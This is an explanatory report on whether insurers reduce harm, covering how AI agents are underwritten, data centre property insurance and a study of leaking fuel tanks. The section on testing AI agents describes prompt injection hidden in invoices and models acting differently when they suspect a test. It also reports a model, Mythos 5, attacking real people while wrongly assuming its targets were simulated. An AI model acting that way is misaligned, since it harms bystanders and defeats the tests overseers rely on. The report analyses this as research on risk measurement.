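A deductible also does little to limit the damage once an accident is under way. *Insurance and Catastrophes* (Zeckhauser, 1995) criticises ordinary contracts for making customers pay heavily towards small losses while leaving them little at stake in large ones. Between the deductible and the policy limit, the insurer pays for any further damage, so the provider gains nothing from containing it. According to Parra and Winter, theory favours a plain deductible where care affects only the chance of an accident, but full cover for small losses and partial cover for large ones where care affects the size of the loss. A single deductible suits a provider badly if it needs both kinds of care, as it may when it needs a separate network to prevent escapes and a quick way to shut down a model that has escaped.

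Under liability cover, even a careful firm may have to pay the deductible, because courts make mistakes. Danzon, in *Liability and liability insurance for medical malpractice*, finds that once the model includes court errors and legal costs, the best liability policy is unlikely to include an automatic deductible.

### What the insurer gains

After the provider builds the network, the insurer's loading falls from $400,000 a year to $200,000. Trout, following the law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue, gives several reasons why an insurer would still want safer customers. Because the insurer has already set the price, it keeps the gain from any reduction in risk during the policy period. Lower premiums attract new customers, and those willing to take precautions are often the profitable ones. Large companies may also be buying the insurer's expertise as much as its money. Some scholars argue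 that insurers sometimes encourage risk to increase long-term demand for their products, but others dispute this.

Research is harder for an insurer to justify than a discount, because an insurer with a tenth of the market gets only about a tenth of the savings. If a $3 million study cut expected claims by $10 million a year across the industry, that insurer would save $1 million before its policies came up for renewal. Rivals who had read the study could then undercut its premiums. The insurer would lose money on the study, even though the industry as a whole would save more than three times the study's cost in the first year.

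The insurer could keep the results secret, but then only its own customers would benefit. A single insurer for the whole industry would avoid this problem, which is one reason Trout's policy proposal favours a specialised monopolist.

### Trout's test of net effects

Insurance can therefore make a firm more or less careful than it would be if it faced liability uninsured. Trout offers a test for which is more likely. The first factor is how distorted the firm's incentives were before it bought cover, because that determines how much insurance could improve them. If they were already right, insurance can't improve them and may make them worse. The second factor is how well the insurer counters moral hazard, which determines how much of the possible improvement it achieves. When the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard that the policy creates, Trout calls the result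 a net regulatory effect.

For the $500 million accident, the table gives the annual value of the separate network to two providers under strict liability, with a policy limit of $50 million. It ignores the small effect of the premium on each provider's assets.

| Provider's assets | No insurance | Insured, insurer sees the network | Insured, insurer can't see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $0.2 million | $0.9 million | $0.2 million |
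| $1 billion | $5 million | $5.2 million | $4.5 million |

Spread over three years, the network costs $400,000 a year. The large provider would build it in every case, but the small one would build it only if it had insurance and the insurer could see the result. Even then, the small provider's incentive would be less than a fifth of the $5 million that the network is worth to society. Insurance could also stop the large provider from building the network. If it cost $4.8 million a year, the large provider would build it without insurance, but not if it were insured by a company that couldn't see the network.

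Trout's test covers other distortions besides judgment-proofness, including competition and overconfidence. A fair premium doesn't change the behavior of a firm racing to release its product, because the firm weighs the same costs and benefits as before. If skipping the work on the network brought a launch forward by a month and earned an extra $10 million, a $700,000 discount would be unlikely to change the decision. Trout expects insurers to make a difference here only when they do more than set prices, for example by enforcing safety codes or refusing cover.

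Trout's employer, AIUC, sells AI insurance, but the test can show that insurance increases net harm just as easily as it can show a decrease. Its main weakness is that it has no common scale for comparing the distortions with the insurer's efforts. Trout doesn't try to measure either, so two people could accept the test and still disagree about whether insurance would make a particular AI developer safer.

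Insurers usually spend more on prevention for one large policy than for many small ones, because each inspection costs money. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million, twice the largest limit AIUC offers, get a disproportionate share of attention. In a new market, insurers usually sell small policies, do little modelling and learn from claims what they should have charged. They can't afford to learn about catastrophes that way, and Trout finds that they typically leave the market instead.

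## How insurers assess an AI system without a loss history

Insurers can learn from past claims if next year's risks resemble last year's. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents change too quickly for that. The length of the tasks that coding agents can finish without help doubles about every four months, so it grows about eightfold over a one-year policy. New uses and new weaknesses appear at a similar pace.

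An insurer working from 2023 claims might overestimate how often AI fails and underestimate the largest losses. By AIUC's index, AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Meanwhile, the worst incidents became more expensive. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements from its AI search feature that had allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

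Older claims are still a fair guide to what an ordinary failure costs, because a data breach or a piece of bad financial advice leads to much the same legal bill whether an AI agent or an employee was responsible. But the insurer doesn't have a failure rate for the particular agent it is about to cover. Trout and colleagues propose estimating one from audits and tests.

Many of the paper's 37 authors would gain from a larger market. Four of them, including Trout, work for AIUC, although the paper's disclosure gives the number as three. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the brokers Aon and Tysers. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, is one of those the paper compares. Only Trout endorses every claim in the paper.

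### The application

If a retailer wanted cover for an AI agent that pays a million supplier invoices a year, most insurers would look at the retailer's revenue, headcount, sector and past claims, as they would for a company selling payroll software. Joerg Proeve, a consultant and former chief operating officer of a cyber insurance agency, describes this practice in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Only a handful of firms assess the AI itself.

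Trout and colleagues propose that the insurer ask whether the agent recommends payments or makes them, how much a person oversees it, and whether it works with other agents. The insurer would also ask who at the retailer is responsible for AI risk, what that person knows about AI, and what powers they have. Trout and colleagues suspect these answers are among the most useful an underwriter can get.

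Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that an agent's authority should be one of the main factors in the price of cover, because greater authority makes claims both more frequent and larger. The same model may carry little risk when it drafts text for an employee to check, and far more when it has access to a payment system.

Applicants don't always answer insurers' questions correctly. Cyber insurers used to ask whether a company had multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Proeve recalls that applicants ticked "yes", but half the time they hadn't set it up properly. Insurers didn't start checking for themselves until the ransomware attacks of 2020 and 2021 forced them to.

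### The audit

An auditor can check the answers against a published standard. Trout and colleagues compare how specific four standards are, using invented facts as an example.

| Standard | Can a company get certified? | Rule on invented facts | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | Yes | None; the company defines its own checks | Every few years |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | Recommends ways to measure and reduce them | Every few years |
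| STAR for AI | Yes | A general check on invalid outputs | Unknown |
| AIUC-1 | Yes | Specific safeguards and a passed third-party test | Quarterly |

In this comparison, which AIUC's staff helped write, AIUC-1 looks the most useful to an underwriter. They acknowledge that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than the ISO standard and that its requirements keep changing. It has no controls for the cloud and model providers the agent depends on.

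Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, describes the process for ElevenLabs, which holds the certificate. AIUC-1 has 130 controls, of which 65 are mandatory and the rest depend on what the agent does. Certification takes four to eight weeks. It begins with a search for gaps in the company's safeguards, which the company must then fix. Next, AIUC attacks the live system to see whether it will leak data, invent facts or take unsafe actions. Finally, an outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent passes.

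The repairs are what prevent losses, and the company has to make them before it gets the certificate. It is less clear whether the company recovers their cost from the insurer. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that certified systems could get better insurance terms, just as drivers do for airbags and anti-lock brakes. A company may care more about having a certificate to show customers who ask about safety.

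In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser sees several weaknesses in this arrangement. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company chooses which system to certify. It also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC accredits those auditors, writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

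AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses, which wasn't true of the rating agencies. This argument is only partly convincing, because AIUC, as a managing general agent, risks its backers' money before its own. For the ElevenLabs policy, the backer is Beazley.

### What tests can price

Underwriters need to know how often an agent fails and how much damage it can do. Trout and colleagues use a different test for each. Performance evaluations measure how often the agent makes mistakes on realistic tasks. Red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, gives an idea of the worst it might do.

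Suppose the insurer gives the retailer's agent n invoices, chosen independently from the same mix it will handle in use, and it makes no mistakes. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an AI agent that processes invoices completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03%, at 95% confidence. At a million invoices a year, that means up to 300 expected failures. If each failure costs $5,000, the expected loss is at most $1.5 million a year.

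An insurer that began by treating every failure rate as equally plausible would now expect a smaller loss, about 100 failures a year costing $500,000 in total. But a cautious insurer might charge something closer to the upper bound. If the agent instead completed 100,000 trials without a failure, that bound would fall to $150,000, so the retailer could save money by paying for more tests even if the agent stayed the same.

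If the agent failed five of the 10,000 trials, the best estimate would be 500 failures a year and the upper bound about 1,050. The retailer would know which invoices had caused the failures, so it could correct the fault and ask for a new test, with new invoices, before agreeing a price.

An insurer can learn almost nothing about a rare disaster from the same method. Suppose one invoice in a billion contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to give away the retailer's bank credentials, at a cost of $500 million. The chance of this in a given year is about 0.1%, so the expected loss is $500,000, as much as from all the ordinary failures together. Yet a test with 10,000 invoices has only a one in 100,000 chance of including such an invoice. The insurer would need three billion clean trials to bring the upper bound down to one in a billion. With 10,000 clean trials, it can rule out only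 a rate of more than 300 such disasters a year.

Red teaming avoids part of this problem because testers can write the malicious invoice themselves. If the attack works, the retailer can fix the weakness. If it fails, the insurer learns only that these testers didn't find a way in. Either way, the insurer doesn't learn how often criminals will try.

Limiting what the agent can do is more reliable. An agent without access to the bank credentials can't give them away. Trout and colleagues similarly want lower premiums for defences that block an attack by design, such as CaMeL, which keeps the instructions an agent follows separate from the data it reads. They contrast these with filters that look for suspicious text, which an inventive attacker may get past.

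### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs, whose platform runs more than three million voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling, was the first company to insure its agents on the basis of an AIUC-1 certificate. According to ElevenLabs, the agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Testers based the scenarios on documented AI failures, including invented facts and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text or speech that the agent processes. The policy can pay, for instance, if an agent gives a customer incorrect information.

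The insurer's main requirement was the certificate, so ElevenLabs had to meet the mandatory controls, pass the tests and accept new tests every quarter. ElevenLabs also describes three layers of safeguards: simulated attacks before an agent goes live, moderation that can end an unsafe conversation, and automated checks on every call. It presents these as part of its existing approach to safety, so it is hard to tell how much the insurance changed what the company does.

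In its announcement, ElevenLabs gave the number of tests but not the number of failures. The average category had about 417 tests. Even if the agents passed all of them, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for one category would be 0.7%, or about one failure in 140 attempts. That rate would apply to attacks like those in the tests, and most callers aren't attacking the agent. To set a price, an underwriter would also have to estimate how many callers are attackers.

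ElevenLabs' customers show more sign of prevention. The Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified a voice agent that answers questions about homes, and ElevenLabs reports that the process made the agent safer. It took four weeks and less than two hours of engineering time to configure the tests. This was possible because agents on the ElevenLabs platform start with up to 75% of the requirements met. The platform's safeguards can therefore protect many companies, but a fault in the platform could affect them all.

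Munich Re's performance guarantees pay out based on a test score, so the insurer doesn't have to convert the score into a loss. This works only where the buyer and the insurer can agree on a measure. A guarantee of average accuracy wouldn't cover the loss if a highly accurate agent made one ruinous payment.

### From a test result to a premium

Trout and colleagues combine the results in a formula:

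premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a failure, probability is the failure rate per task, and exposure is the number of tasks. The next two factors adjust for the system's features and the industry that uses it, and the last adjusts for accumulation risk.

For the invoice agent, the first three terms come to $5,000 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000, or $500,000. Suppose the insurer uses a system factor of 0.8 because an employee reviews unusual payments, a sector factor of 1.2, an accumulation factor of 1.1 and a profit margin of 10%. The premium is then about $587,000. Without the review, the system factor would be 1 and the premium about $733,000, so it lowers the retailer's premium by about $147,000 a year.

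These factors are made up for the example, and Trout and colleagues don't supply real ones. An insurer would have to choose them by judgement until it had enough claims to check them. It would also have to avoid counting a safeguard twice. If the employee was reviewing payments during the test, the measured failure rate already includes the benefit of that review, and the retailer shouldn't get another 20% off. The formula has no separate term for the insurer's expenses, which could be a large part of the price of a small policy with a thorough audit.

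### Conditions, monitoring and renewal

The policy can require the retailer to keep its certificate, and the insurer may refuse a claim if the certificate has lapsed. Trout and colleagues also suggest a second audit after the company has had time to correct any faults. A company that hasn't corrected them would pay more or lose its cover at renewal. The policy can also require the agent to keep detailed logs. If the policy excludes losses caused by a fault in the provider's model, the insurer needs logs to tell that fault from a mistake in how the retailer set up the agent.

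An annual audit can't show what happens between audits. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to obtain usage data from model and cloud providers, which already hold much of it. Car insurers similarly track how much a customer drives. If the retailer's agent went from one million invoices a year to three million, the upper bound on expected losses would rise from $1.5 million to $4.5 million. A premium based on usage would also rise, and it would fall for companies that used their agents less.

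The data could also reveal a change in risk. A provider can see which version of a model a customer is using, whether the customer has turned off content filters, and how often the customer's agent takes actions such as moving money. It might notice that an agent insured for customer support had started to give financial advice. Cyber insurers already have such arrangements with cloud providers, but they are still a proposal for AI.

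Usage data could make past experience a more reliable guide. The invoice agent handles 10,000 invoices in less than four days, and about 83,000 in a month. A month without a failure would cut the upper bound to 36 failures a year, or $180,000 in losses. A busy agent can therefore build up a useful record of small failures before the model changes. The insurer would need the retailer's incident logs as well as its claims, since a $5,000 mistake may fall below the deductible. The logs would still omit failures that nobody noticed, and a supplier who is paid twice may not report it.

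Policyholders and insurers both have reasons to avoid sharing data. Policyholders worry that an insurer will use it against them in a claim dispute. Insurers may prefer not to look because they can be sued if they find a weakness and do nothing about it, as Proeve learned at a cyber insurance agency. Trout and colleagues propose meaningfully lower premiums for customers who allow deeper access.

According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), a start-up called Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad actions, and insure the remaining risk. This arrangement would give the insurer direct control over prevention, but it would also make Harbor's own software a possible cause of the losses it insures.

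At renewal, the insurer can compare a year of incidents with the test results it used to set the original price. If the agent failed far more often in use than in testing, the insurer needs to change both the tests and the premium.

### Doubts about the tests

No one has publicly shown that AI test scores predict insurance losses, according to Proeve. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which Proeve quotes, wrote in June 2026 that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose". Trout and colleagues partly agree, since they consider standard benchmarks too blunt for pricing a particular system. They propose testing the customer's own agent on tasks like those it will do. This is a better test, but the 3/n calculation still depends on how closely the test tasks match the real ones. An insurer that tested an agent on ten thousand versions of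 the same easy invoice would learn very little about how it handles a difficult one.

A test result also applies only to the version that the insurer tested. Even with quarterly retests, a retailer that switched models the day after a test could run the new one untested for almost three months. Requiring a new test after any major change would help, and the insurer could use data from the model provider to check whether the retailer had complied.

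A company may also prepare for the test instead of making its agent safer. AIUC updates its standard every quarter and bases its scenarios on known failures, so a company can predict some of them. This is harmless if the company responds by limiting what the agent can spend, but not if it only trains the agent to handle the expected attacks. Testers can keep some scenarios secret, but they can't stop a company from submitting its safest agent for certification and using a riskier one elsewhere.

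Test recognition is harder to deal with, because the model may behave differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. If an agent behaves well only when it suspects a test, more trials without a failure won't make the risk estimate more accurate.

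A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its automated behavioural audits and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An underwriter therefore can't simply add a margin to the measured failure rate.

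Some models behave worse when they think a situation isn't real. During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation. An insurer could likewise count failures in full and give less weight to clean results.

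These findings come from tests of leading models for dangerous behaviour, whereas an agent paying invoices may have little reason to treat one as a test. Testers can also use copies of past invoices, which should be hard to tell from new ones. Test recognition probably matters less for pricing everyday mistakes than for pricing the risk that an agent will deliberately cause harm.

For that kind of risk, even specialists with unusual access can't be very certain. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, not because of their safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident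 that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples, withheld from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An underwriter would need a numerical estimate of the chance of an accident, because "low" might describe an annual chance of either 0.1% or 1%. For a $500 million accident, the expected loss would be $500,000 a year at 0.1% and $5 million at 1%.

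## How property insurers prevent losses in data centres

Fire is easier to insure against than model misalignment. An insurer can burn server racks in a laboratory to see how well sprinklers work, but a misaligned model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Data centres are also the part of AI infrastructure where insurers already employ engineers to prevent losses.

The owner of a new data centre normally needs two kinds of policy. Builders' risk insurance pays for physical damage during construction, and sometimes for income lost through the delay. Commercial property insurance covers the finished site and often business interruption, according to *The AI Data Center Boom* (2025), a guide for policyholders by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

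Allianz Commercial's *Data centers* (2026) analyses €700 million of claims from across the industry. Fire accounted for well over half of the cost, followed by natural catastrophes, but water damage caused the most claims. By contrast, Risk & Insurance's *Data Center Insurance Capacity Strained as Average Project Values Surge* (2026) reports that severe weather has been the leading cause of loss for three years in the insurer Zurich's American builders' risk policies for data centres. Location probably explains part of the difference. Europe accounts for 53% of the claims in the Allianz data, while American developers are moving into places such as West Texas and Tennessee, where violent storms are common.

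### One campus from design to operation

Suppose a developer plans a campus of four buildings. Each costs $2.5 billion to build and will hold $2.5 billion of servers, so the finished campus is worth $20 billion.

A data centre's location determines much of its flood and wind risk. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, estimates that more than 40% of American data centre capacity is in areas with significant tornado risk, according to ENR's *Billions of Dollars in Data Center Construction Risk Is Uninsured*. Developers often accept these sites because land is cheap and power is available. Many strengthen the buildings, designing them for an EF4 tornado, the second-strongest class.

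An insurer's engineer can review the drawings while changes are still cheap. FM, an American property insurer, sets out what it asks for in *Downtime doesn’t compute at AI data centers* (2025). Large lithium-ion batteries should stand outside, away from the main building, because a damaged battery can overheat in a chain reaction that ends in a fire or an explosion. The plastic partitions between rows of servers and the plastic cable trays above them can also burn. Allianz Commercial warns that a fire suppression system can itself ruin the servers if it goes off by accident. FM's researchers found that water mist can protect an AI data centre, typically with less water than sprinklers.

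Fire from welding or other hot work is a common danger during construction. At one site in 2025, workers were welding along a roof joist after the air-conditioning had been installed but before the permanent fire protection was ready. A spark ignited an air filter, and temporary fire blankets couldn't contain the fire. Allianz reports losses of €50 million to €100 million from such fires. Finishing the fire protection first might have prevented this fire, but it would have caused some delay.

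Before a data centre campus opens, technicians test its power and cooling systems. Allianz wants developers to leave enough time to find faults, which is hard on a compressed schedule. The tests matter more because replacement switchgear, which controls and protects electrical circuits, can take up to 80 weeks to arrive, and a replacement transformer up to 50 weeks. Keeping a spare transformer could therefore prevent almost a year of lost income.

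Once the campus is running, inspectors are mainly concerned with leaks, worn equipment and battery faults. FM recommends a new review whenever a tenant changes what is in the building.

| Stage | Typical safeguards | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Fire walls, separate battery buildings, stronger roofs | Developer |
| Construction | Controls on welding, protected storage for equipment | Contractor, who includes the cost in the price |
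| Commissioning | Time to test power and cooling | Developer, partly through a later opening |
| Operation | Leak detection, maintenance, spare cooling | Operator, or tenants for their own equipment |
| All stages | Design reviews, site inspections, research | Insurer, out of premiums |

The insurer pays for the advice, and the owner pays for nearly everything it recommends. Zurich's engineers spent six times as many hours on data centre reviews in 2025 as in 2020, but the value of the average insured project grew even faster, rising twentyfold over about the same period from roughly $150 million to $3 billion.

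### FM's engineering-led model

FM, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, has built its business around loss prevention. It says these policyholders share the belief that most property losses are preventable. It covers about 1,100 data centres with a total insurable value of $250 billion, according to FM (2026).

FM's engineers work from data sheets, which are technical standards based on the company's fire research and nearly two centuries of losses. Data Sheet 5-32, on data centres, covers building materials, cabling, fire detection, suppression and power. A subsidiary, FM Approvals, tests and certifies products. In 2025 it approved a detector that picks up gas from a failing lithium-ion battery, perhaps early enough for staff to prevent a fire.

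FM gives the data sheets away, and authorities often adopt them in building codes. Washington State University's *Safety Policies and Procedures Manual* cites Data Sheet 5-32 alongside the fire codes. Competitors can use the research too, but FM may be willing to share it because of how much of each risk it holds. It tends to insure all or nearly all of a site, according to Insurance Insider's *Data centre dispatches*, so it keeps most of the savings from its inspections.

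FM's size doesn't show how many fires its engineers have prevented. The average data centre it insures is worth only about $230 million, little more than 1% of the example campus's value, so much of its experience comes from far smaller sites. FM now offers up to $5 billion of cover for the largest data centres with the help of reinsurance, so reinsurers share in the savings from its inspections.

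### Why better protection can make more cover available

When insuring the campus, insurers start from its probable maximum loss, an engineer's estimate of the largest loss that a fire, storm or other event is likely to cause. None will sell $20 billion of cover. The probable maximum loss is usually well below a site's full value, because one event is unlikely to destroy several separate buildings. David Hayhow of the broker Lockton told Insurance Insider that the true exposure of a $10 billion site could be as low as $3 billion.

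On the example campus, suppose the worst likely fire would destroy one building and cost $6 billion, including $1 billion of lost income. The worst likely tornado would damage two buildings and cost $4 billion. The probable maximum loss is the larger figure, $6 billion. If the developer adds fire walls and a suppression system that would confine the fire to a quarter of the building, the fire would cost $1.5 billion. The tornado would then be the worst case, and the probable maximum loss would fall to $4 billion.

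If the annual chance of such a fire is 0.2%, the expected loss from it falls from $12 million to $3 million, which should reduce the premium. Cover also becomes easier to find. In *The coverage ceiling arrives for hyperscale data centers*, Snape reports that brokers put Munich Re's net capacity for one construction project at about $250 million. It would take 24 insurers with that limit to cover a $6 billion loss, but only 16 to cover $4 billion.

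More fire protection could lower the premium but not the probable maximum loss, which is now based on the tornado. To reduce that loss, the developer would have to strengthen the roofs or move the buildings further apart.

### One campus in layers

Insurers often divide cover for a large site into layers, each of which starts to pay when a loss exceeds the layer below. The table shows how the owner of the example campus, with its new fire protection, might insure losses up to $4 billion. The last column uses Swiss Re's estimate that natural catastrophes could cause close to $10 billion of losses at a single site.

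| Part of the loss | Who pays | $1.5 billion fire | $4 billion tornado | $10 billion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | Owner | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $100 million to $1 billion | Primary insurers | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| $1 billion to $2.5 billion | Middle layer | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $2.5 billion to $4 billion | Top layer | None | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
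| Above $4 billion | Owner | None | None | $6 billion |

The layers also divide the benefit of prevention. By reducing a $6 billion fire to $1.5 billion, the fire protection saves the insurers of the middle and top layers $2.5 billion and the owner $2 billion. It saves the primary insurers nothing, because even the smaller fire uses up their layer. They gain from precautions that stop a fire from starting, such as controls on welding, but not from walls that contain a large one, whereas an insurer that covers every layer gains from both.

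### The shortage of cover

S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* puts the insurable value of the largest sites at $20 billion to $30 billion each. Insurers and brokers have responded by assembling larger amounts of cover. Figures for this cover come from FM, Aon (2026) and the broker Marsh's January and August 2026 announcements.

| Source of cover | Most it offers for one placement | What it covers |
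|---|---|---|
| FM | $5 billion | Data centres and power generation |
| Aon's lifecycle programme | $5 billion | Construction and operation |
| Marsh's Nimbus | $2.7 billion | Construction |
| Marsh's Stratus | $10 billion | Operating sites of US-based companies |

These totals are maximums and aren't guaranteed. The 30 insurers and other capital providers in Stratus decide separately whether to back each site. The totals also can't be added together, because the brokers probably rely on many of the same insurers. Aon has placed as much as $8.5 billion of cover for one project, but Sedat Kunt of Marsh told ENR that mega data centres usually have limits between $1.5 billion and $3.5 billion.

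Patricia Kwan of S&P estimates that insurance covers "only a third, maybe at best half" of a large campus's value, which leaves half to two-thirds uninsured. ENR's summary gives a lower uninsured share of a third to a half, and *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) puts it at up to half. None of these figures measures how much an owner is likely to lose. The example campus has no cover for 80% of its value, yet its policy would pay all but $100 million of the loss from the worst likely event. *Over-insured data centers are a growing problem, Willis says* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the broker Willis considers over-insurance a growing problem because demand for cover has outpaced risk measurement at many sites.

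More capital alone may not close the gap. Swiss Re, quoted by Artemis, says the main constraint is "not the availability of capital, but insurability". Lost income is a large part of the problem. Kunt says Marsh could arrange $8 billion or $9 billion of construction cover for a project that didn't also want insurance against a delayed opening, because the lost rent can almost equal the cost of construction. Precautions that shorten a rebuild, such as keeping spare transformers, might therefore help projects get more cover.

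Better protection at one campus helps an insurer less if the insurer also covers neighbouring campuses. Developers are building many data centres close together, and several companies at one campus may each buy their own insurance. Aon's Caroline St. Clair told ENR that these companies' combined property can be worth more than $50 billion. S&P expects investors to supply some of the capacity that insurers lack, through securities such as catastrophe bonds.

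### How lenders give an insurer's advice force

A developer can ignore the advice of an insurer's engineer if it doesn't need insurance, but a developer that needs a loan often needs insurance to get it. Allianz describes comprehensive insurance as a prerequisite for financing large data centres. If the loan for the example campus requires insurance, and the insurer refuses to cover the campus until the batteries are outside, the developer has to move them to get the loan, even if the lender knows nothing about battery fires.

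In March 2026, Blackstone and other investors reportedly passed on data centre debt because the projects had too little insurance, according to Moody's analysts cited in *Global data center boom colliding with escalating natural hazards, supply chain risks* (Snape, 2026). The investors objected to the amount of cover, not to missing safeguards. The case shows that insurers could influence a developer's choices, but not how often they use that influence to make a building safer.

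Lenders can also weaken the reward for prevention. Many want cover for the full value of a project, even when the probable maximum loss is much lower. If the lender insists on $20 billion for the example campus, the fire protection doesn't reduce the amount of insurance the developer has to obtain. Zurich's *Data center risks right now* argues that insuring the estimated maximum loss can be more appropriate for widely spaced buildings. Insurers have an interest in this approach, because someone else pays for any loss above the estimate. The lenders' caution is reasonable, since ENR reports that no hyperscale campus has yet had a loss large enough to test these estimates.

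The largest cloud companies depend less on either party. They can pay for much of the loss from a disaster themselves, often through a captive insurer, so they keep most of the benefit of preventing it.

### What property cover leaves out

Property insurance often doesn't cover the most common data centre failures. In an Uptime Institute survey cited by FM, half of data centre operators had suffered an "impactful outage" in the past three years, most often because of a power problem. An outage without physical damage rarely triggers a property policy (Wood, 2026, *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy*). The insurer therefore has little to gain from preventing such an outage, even though the operator may lose as much as $9,000 a minute.

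Harmful models concern property insurers even less. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, the servers running the model suffer no damage and the data centre keeps earning money. Good fire protection and spare cooling keep dangerous models online as reliably as safe ones. Insuring the building also does not protect businesses that lose money when a model provider fails.

Brokers can add other kinds of cover, but in much smaller amounts. Aon offers up to $5 billion for construction, property damage and lost income, but $400 million for cyber attacks and technology errors. The smaller cover doesn't necessarily lead anyone to examine a tenant's AI models, and the engineer who inspects the batteries has no reason to ask about the models.

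## What other industries show about insurers reducing harm

It is hard to tell how many fires an insurer's engineers prevent, because nobody can see how the same data centre would have fared without their advice. To measure an insurer's effect on harm, researchers need to compare similar businesses that faced the same dangers under different insurance. The best study of this kind is about petrol stations.

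### Leaking fuel tanks

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can corrode and leak into drinking water. In the late 1980s, the American government began requiring tank owners to show that they could pay for a clean-up, through private insurance or a state fund. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, which all set up funds in 1988 or 1989. Owners typically paid a flat fee of $100 a tank each year, whatever its age or condition, and a fuel tax covered most of the cost.

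By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance, which was priced by risk. In 2004, one insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank at least 35 years old. At that insurer's rates, a station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, compared with nothing under a flat fee. Yin and colleagues estimated that the earlier replacement would cost the owner about $2,700.

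| State | Insurance from mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell further than Illinois's, by an extra 1.53 leaks per 100 sites, or 23% of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, which saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

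Every owner in Michigan had to switch insurance, and owners elsewhere had no reason to leave a subsidised fund. The results therefore can't be explained by careful owners choosing different insurance from careless ones, as they might be in most comparisons of this kind. Michigan's owners closed about the same proportion of their sites as owners in Illinois, but the sites they closed had been leakier, which accounts for about half of Michigan's greater improvement. The other half came from sites that stayed open throughout, where the number of tanks more than 20 years old rose by 31% in Illinois but didn't rise in Michigan.

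The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5 per 100 sites. By that comparison, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks rather than 3,000. Some owners may also have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely because owners who failed to report a leak faced a fine of $11,000 a day, and inspectors checked for leaks whenever a tank was removed. They wanted other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that had since closed their own funds.

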